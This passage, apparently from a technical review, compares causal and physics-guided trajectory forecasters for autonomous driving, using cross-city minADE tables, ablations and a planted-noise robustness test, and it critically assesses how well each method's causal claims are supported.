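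Here x and y give the position, v is the speed, θ the heading, δ the steering angle, L the wheelbase and a the acceleration. These equations hold in every city. A small network estimates how fast heading and speed change, and a solver turns the estimates into a path. Attention layers then adjust the path to the surroundings, so the final forecast does not have to satisfy the equations exactly.

| Training → test | Best other method, minADE | Physics-guided model, minADE | Miss rates |
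|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Pittsburgh) → nuScenes | 1.036 m | 0.897 m | 46.5% → 39.8% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | 0.745 m | 0.720 m | 31.7% → 31.5% |

The advantage is 13 per cent in the first row and 3 per cent in the second. The training sets were similar in size, at roughly 35,000 and 49,000 scenes, but the Waymo scenes came from six cities and included more turns. Varied data may therefore provide much of the same benefit as the special design, although the test data also differ.

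On nuScenes, the error was 1.484 m with neither the feature split nor the vehicle equations, 1.010 m with only the feature split, 1.031 m with only the equations, and 0.853 m with both. The feature split thus helps about as much as the equations, but this does not show that the model stopped using city-specific cues, because discarding half of the map features could also help by reducing overfitting in general.

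The error is sensitive to the choice to put half of the features in the common group. It was 0.999 m with 40 per cent of them there and 0.972 m with 60 per cent. Zong and colleagues chose this share and the weight of the penalty using results on nuScenes, so the cities were not entirely unseen. They don't report accuracy for familiar cities or any test in which a single named cue changes.

### A causal method and the planted noise cue

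Wang, Liao and colleagues (*Beyond Patterns*, 2025) tested their forecaster with the noise formula from the planted-cue experiments. The forecaster combines two corrections. One averages forecasts over several generated versions of the map, so that no single road layout dominates. The other subtracts a counterfactual forecast made with the target agent's history set to zero, much like the method that gave little protection against the noise cue on ETH-UCY.

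They trained on nuScenes with α at 1 and 2 and tested at 8 and 16. The table gives minADE for five predicted paths.

| Forecaster | Original data | α = 8 | α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Patterns* | 1.17 m | 1.32 m | 1.40 m |
| NEST | 1.18 m | 1.45 m | 1.59 m |
| DEMO | 1.20 m | 1.49 m | 1.55 m |

The new forecaster's error rises by 20 per cent at α = 16, against 35 per cent for NEST and 29 per cent for DEMO. This advantage may not come from the causal corrections. Wang and colleagues tested the forecaster without them only on the original data, where minADE rose from 1.17 to 1.59 m, and in that test they also replaced the decoder with a simpler one. The resulting version did far worse than NEST, which has neither correction, so the changes probably removed more than a causal adjustment. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether the noise reading is a separate input or disturbs the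 positions, so their results are not directly comparable with those on ETH-UCY.

### Requirements, tests and costs

The next table compares what each method needs, how directly researchers tested it, and how the ordinary error changed. A minus sign means the forecasts became more accurate.

| Method | Extra information needed | Test against the claimed cue | Change in ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
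| Dropping stationary agents | None | Deletion of non-causal agents | −9% |
| Dropping labelled agents | Human labels | Deletion of non-causal agents | −6% |
| CRiTIC | None | Deletion of non-causal agents, with and without the gates | +3 to +15% for the ego vehicle, −1% for other agents |
| CaDeT | None | Deletion of non-causal agents, but not without the causal parts | −24% on Argoverse 2 |
| Information bottleneck | None | Deletion of causal and of non-causal agents | −2 to +4% |
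| Ranking loss | A simulator that can rerun scenes | True effects, in simulation only | −3% on basketball |
| Physics-guided model | None | None | Not reported |
| *Beyond Patterns* | None | Planted noise, but not without the causal parts | −26% on nuScenes |

The invariance penalty tested earlier needs data from several environments. It has also been tested the most directly, because the researchers knew exactly which cue they had planted.

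For real pedestrians and unseen cities, the only evidence for the ranking loss and the physics-guided model is better average accuracy. CaDeT and *Beyond Patterns* also report only average accuracy as evidence that their causal components produce the results. Better average accuracy may justify using a method, but a larger network or better regularisation can also improve it.

The methods that need no extra information are the easiest to adopt, but they have little basis for distinguishing a cause from a consistent coincidence. The physics-guided model is a partial exception because it includes equations that hold everywhere. Labels, reruns and separate environments supply outside evidence, within the limits already described.

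A matched control would make the filters easier to judge. Researchers could train the same network with a filter that blocks the same share of neighbours at random, then delete causal and non-causal agents in turn. If CRiTIC's gates select the right neighbours, its predictions should change more than the control's when a causal agent is deleted, and no more than the control's when a non-causal agent is deleted.
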